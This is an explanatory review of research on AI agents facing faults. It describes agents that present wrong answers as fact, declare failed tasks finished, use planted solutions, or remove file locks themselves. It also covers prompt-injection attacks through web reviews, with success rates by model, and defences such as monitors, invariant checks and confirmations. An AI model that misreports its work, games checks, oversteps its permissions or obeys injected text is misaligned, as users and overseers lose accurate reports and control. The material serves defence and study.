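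Instructing agents in the prompt to check every result made no clear difference. Detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%, although Kraishan tested the instruction on only one pair of models.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) examined what agents report after a fault. They gave four agents 30 tasks with real files and databases, and introduced nine kinds of fault across 2,100 runs.

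| Model | Wrong answer stated as fact | Correct answer | Reported a failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Incomplete data of this kind led to confident wrong answers in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% when the computer refused access to a file. To check that the content caused the difference, Kaynar and colleagues kept the fault in the same place and changed only what the tool returned. Misleading partial data produced wrong answers in 35.2% of runs, compared with 16.0% when the tool returned an explicit refusal.

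The lamp purchase could fail in the same way. If the order history silently returns only the ten latest orders, the March order may be missing, and the agent could buy whatever lamp it finds instead.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from reasoning in writing before acting, confident wrong answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. But in Kraishan's trials, models trained to reason at length detected faults at a rate 9.3 percentage points lower than their ordinary counterparts, and the difference was clearest in the Qwen family. The ordinary models could still work through a problem in their messages, so a likely explanation is that some reasoning helps but more doesn't necessarily help further.

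A denied permission isn't always a fault. DeepSeek-V4 recovered from denied permissions in 9.7% of runs, and in 81.9% once the researchers let it change the permissions itself. Recovering this way counts as a success in a test where the locked file is an obstacle. In an office, somebody may have locked the file on purpose, so an agent should normally report a lock before trying to remove it.

### Tasks wrongly reported as finished

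Yin and colleagues ran the same 519 tasks on ordinary copies of websites and on copies with one change that a competent user could work around. Some changes added decoy records or slowed the site down. Others made a click on a button do nothing, or displayed a success message when nothing had happened. The last column gives the share of runs on changed sites in which the agent declared a failed task finished.

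| Model | Success on unmodified sites | Success on changed sites | "Finished" runs that had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 85% |

People attempted 140 of the tasks. Their success rate fell from 76.4% to 66.4% on a first attempt, and from 80.7% to 75.0% when they repeated the task. The changes lowered people's success rate much less than the agents'.

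False success messages caused more failures than any other group of changes of similar size. Agents failed 70% of these runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, submitted a product return, received a false confirmation and declared the task finished without checking the order's status. In 75% of the failures that Yin and colleagues classified for these six agents, the agent stopped while a required change was still missing. More time wouldn't have helped much, because the agents ended these runs themselves, but reopening the order page probably would have.

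This kind of check is much easier for software than for a robot. Software can look at an order again in a few seconds without altering it, while a robot may have to lift a box to check whether it is properly sealed. The lamp agent should therefore confirm the order in the order history and ignore the message on the checkout page.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, including Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so these figures are probably too pessimistic for an agent built today. It is less clear how quickly the problem shrinks as models improve. On the modified sites, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 42% of the tasks it could do on the unmodified ones, and the much weaker GPT-5.4 mini failed on 68%. But a model can improve at finishing tasks without improving as much at reporting when it has failed. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered from tool faults almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but gave confident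 wrong answers more than three times as often.

### Unexpected information that agents don't use

An agent may also see the information it needs and fail to act on it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in three sets of tasks. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, the help text described a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". The model gpt-oss-120b came across this text in 97.5% of attempts but used the command in 0.5%. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, three models came across the planted file in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or ran it in 37% to 50%.

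Two other results fit inattention better than reluctance to cheat, though reluctance may explain some of the cases in which models left solutions unused. When gpt-oss-120b had a larger reasoning budget, the share of discovered solutions it used on Terminal-Bench rose from 18% to 46%. On a set of programming tasks, agents used fewer of the solutions when they had a text editor as well as a command line, and there is no obvious reason an editor would make a model more reluctant to cheat.

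In the lamp purchase, the agent could therefore have both the old and new account numbers in its context without raising an alarm. It could also notice the difference but assume that the supplier had changed banks, as suppliers sometimes do. Kraishan tried to count such cases, but the human and model codings of the messages disagreed too often to give a reliable rate.

A language model is more likely to fail this way than a robot's detector because it can write fluent reasons to dismiss a warning, which the detector cannot do. A sensible precaution is to require evidence from outside the suspicious page. For example, the agent could accept the new account once the manager has confirmed it by calling the supplier on a number from an old invoice, but a polite note on the new invoice would not be enough.

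### Checks outside the model

Designers could ask a second model to judge the first one's work. Kaynar and colleagues tried this in an early version of their monitor, and the second model rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. It often had no better way than the first to tell whether an answer was right.

They then moved most of the final check into ordinary code. The program extracts the main figures from the agent's answer and looks for them in the tool outputs. If the answer is a total or an average, the program recalculates it. In the final check, a model judges only whether the agent has answered a different question from the one asked. A model also monitors the run for problems. With this monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and confident wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%.

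The monitor helped much less with incomplete data, reducing wrong answers only from 38.3% to 32.1%. If the agent receives half a table and adds it up correctly, the sum matches the data it received, so comparing the two doesn't show that the other half is missing. Telling the agent never to invent figures didn't help with these faults either, because the agent didn't detect that anything was missing.

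*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) uses relations that must hold between several answers from the same tool. For any condition A,

N(A) + N(not A) = N(all),

where N is the number of records. Suppose the supplier's catalogue has 200 lamps and the agent asks how many are in stock. If the tool silently ignores the condition, it returns 200 for lamps in stock, 200 for lamps out of stock and 200 for all lamps. The first two should add up to 200, but they add up to 400.

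This is the two-thermometer method applied to software. Ordinary changes in stock cancel out, and the fault remains. It also has the same weakness, because the three counts still add up if the tool drops the same half of the catalogue from all of them.

The paper's system, SilentGuard, declines to answer when it finds such a contradiction. When 25% of tasks contained faults, it answered 67% of all tasks and got 3.3% of those answers wrong, compared with 24.6% for an agent with no guard. Assuming the unguarded agent answered every task, the guard reduced the share of tasks answered correctly from about 75% to 65%. That tradeoff makes sense for a payment, where a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer, but not for a guess at how busy a restaurant will be.

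Agents also need permission to say that they cannot determine an answer. After a warning, they still gave wrong answers 70.1% of the time, apparently because they tended to give a number regardless of the evidence. A short prompt that allowed "cannot be determined" as an answer reduced this to 18.2%, although the rate ranged from 0% to 59% across models. The same prompt had no effect without the evidence of a fault.

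### Web pages that give the agent orders

The review that tells AI agents to change the delivery address is a *prompt injection*, text written to take over an agent's behaviour and placed where the agent will read it. Most anomalies in a warehouse are accidents, but an injection comes from someone who can try again with different wording, so past success rates are a weaker guide to future ones.

An agent may follow a web page's instructions about how to use the page, but only the user may change the intended outcome. Under this rule, the agent can enter a postcode when a page requires one, but it should not follow the review, because that would send the lamps somewhere else. A ban on following any instructions on a web page would stop the agent from working. It would rule out entering the postcode, and also following the notice about double clicks in StressWeb, which the agents should have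 followed.

Earlier agents were easy to mislead. In *WAREX* (2025), even the best agent clicked a malicious pop-up 87% of the time. Newer models are much more resistant, though how often attacks succeed still varies widely with the setting. The Opus 4.5 figures below are from Anthropic. The Opus 4.6 figures are from its February 2026 system card, as reported by VentureBeat. The rest are from the Opus 5 system card, as reported by The Decoder.

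| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Web browser, with an attacker that tries many techniques | 8.0% for the model alone, 1.4% with improved safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, up to 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
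| Claude Opus 4.8 | Test by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same Gray Swan test | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |

On the Gray Swan test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 scored 2.6% and 2.8%. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates when attacks came directly in the chat and higher ones when they came through tools and outside content, which is the route that matters for an agent reading reviews.

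The number of attempts matters as much as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted most single attacks through a graphical interface but failed in most cases when the attacker could keep trying. Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is a very good result, but even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, it would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

Resistance to injection also doesn't cover every kind of fraud. A forged invoice with a new account number needs no instructions to the agent, so a defence that looks for commands would miss it. Training could also make an agent ignore too much. If it learns to disregard anything on a page that resembles a command, it may miss a genuine notice that the lamps have been recalled, which would be the same excessive invariance seen in the image classifiers.

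### When to pause and ask

Stopping could be dangerous or expensive for the box robot, but the lamp agent can usually leave the basket full and wait, so a pause mainly takes up the manager's attention. In Kraishan's trials, agents treated 26.8% of good results as problems. An agent that paused at that rate on every call would interrupt the manager needlessly about twice in a task with seven tool calls.

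The cost rule for responses works better. Suppose a question costs $1 of the manager's time and would always prevent a mistaken payment of $800. Asking is then worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 800, a low threshold for an unfamiliar account number. A wrong click on a search page does almost no harm, so the agent should try again without asking.

The instructions that researchers give to agents, or score them by, differ on what should happen next:

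| Source | Response to something unexpected |
|---|---|
| Kraishan's prompt for agents | Keep working towards the goal |
| Kaynar and colleagues' guide for their monitor | Retry a temporary fault once or twice; don't retry a refusal; use another source or report honestly that the data is unavailable |
| GUI-Robust | Treat waiting and asking a person as possible correct actions |

*AgentHeal* (2026) tests another response, in which agents that meet login walls, paywalls or removed pages have to find a different resource that still meets the user's goal. Yang and colleagues instead wanted UI-TARS to report the unexpected login page. Either response can be right, depending on the intended outcome. Another website will do if the manager only wants to know how tall the lamp is. But if the manager wants to buy from the usual supplier, going elsewhere would break the first line of the list, so the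 agent should ask for help with the login.

Developers also design agents to pause for the user's approval. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists user confirmations among the controls for an agent that can operate a remote browser, run commands and read connected accounts such as Google Drive. A confirmation protects the user only if the user reads it. Someone who has approved many harmless actions is likely to approve the next one without reading the request, for the same reason that operators come to disregard frequent alarms.

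If the manager reads, say, 90% of prompts when each purchase triggers one but only 20% when each triggers 40, the extra 39 prompts make the purchase less safe.

The wording probably matters too. A manager may quickly approve a request that only asks "Pay $800 to your lamp supplier?", but is more likely to check the account number if the agent writes "This account number differs from the one on your last six invoices."

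The program that runs the agent should then enforce the manager's answer. It can record the payee, amount and delivery address that the manager approved, and block the payment if any of them changes before the agent clicks the button. This check doesn't rely on the model to notice the change, so it works even if a note on the checkout page persuades the model to go ahead.
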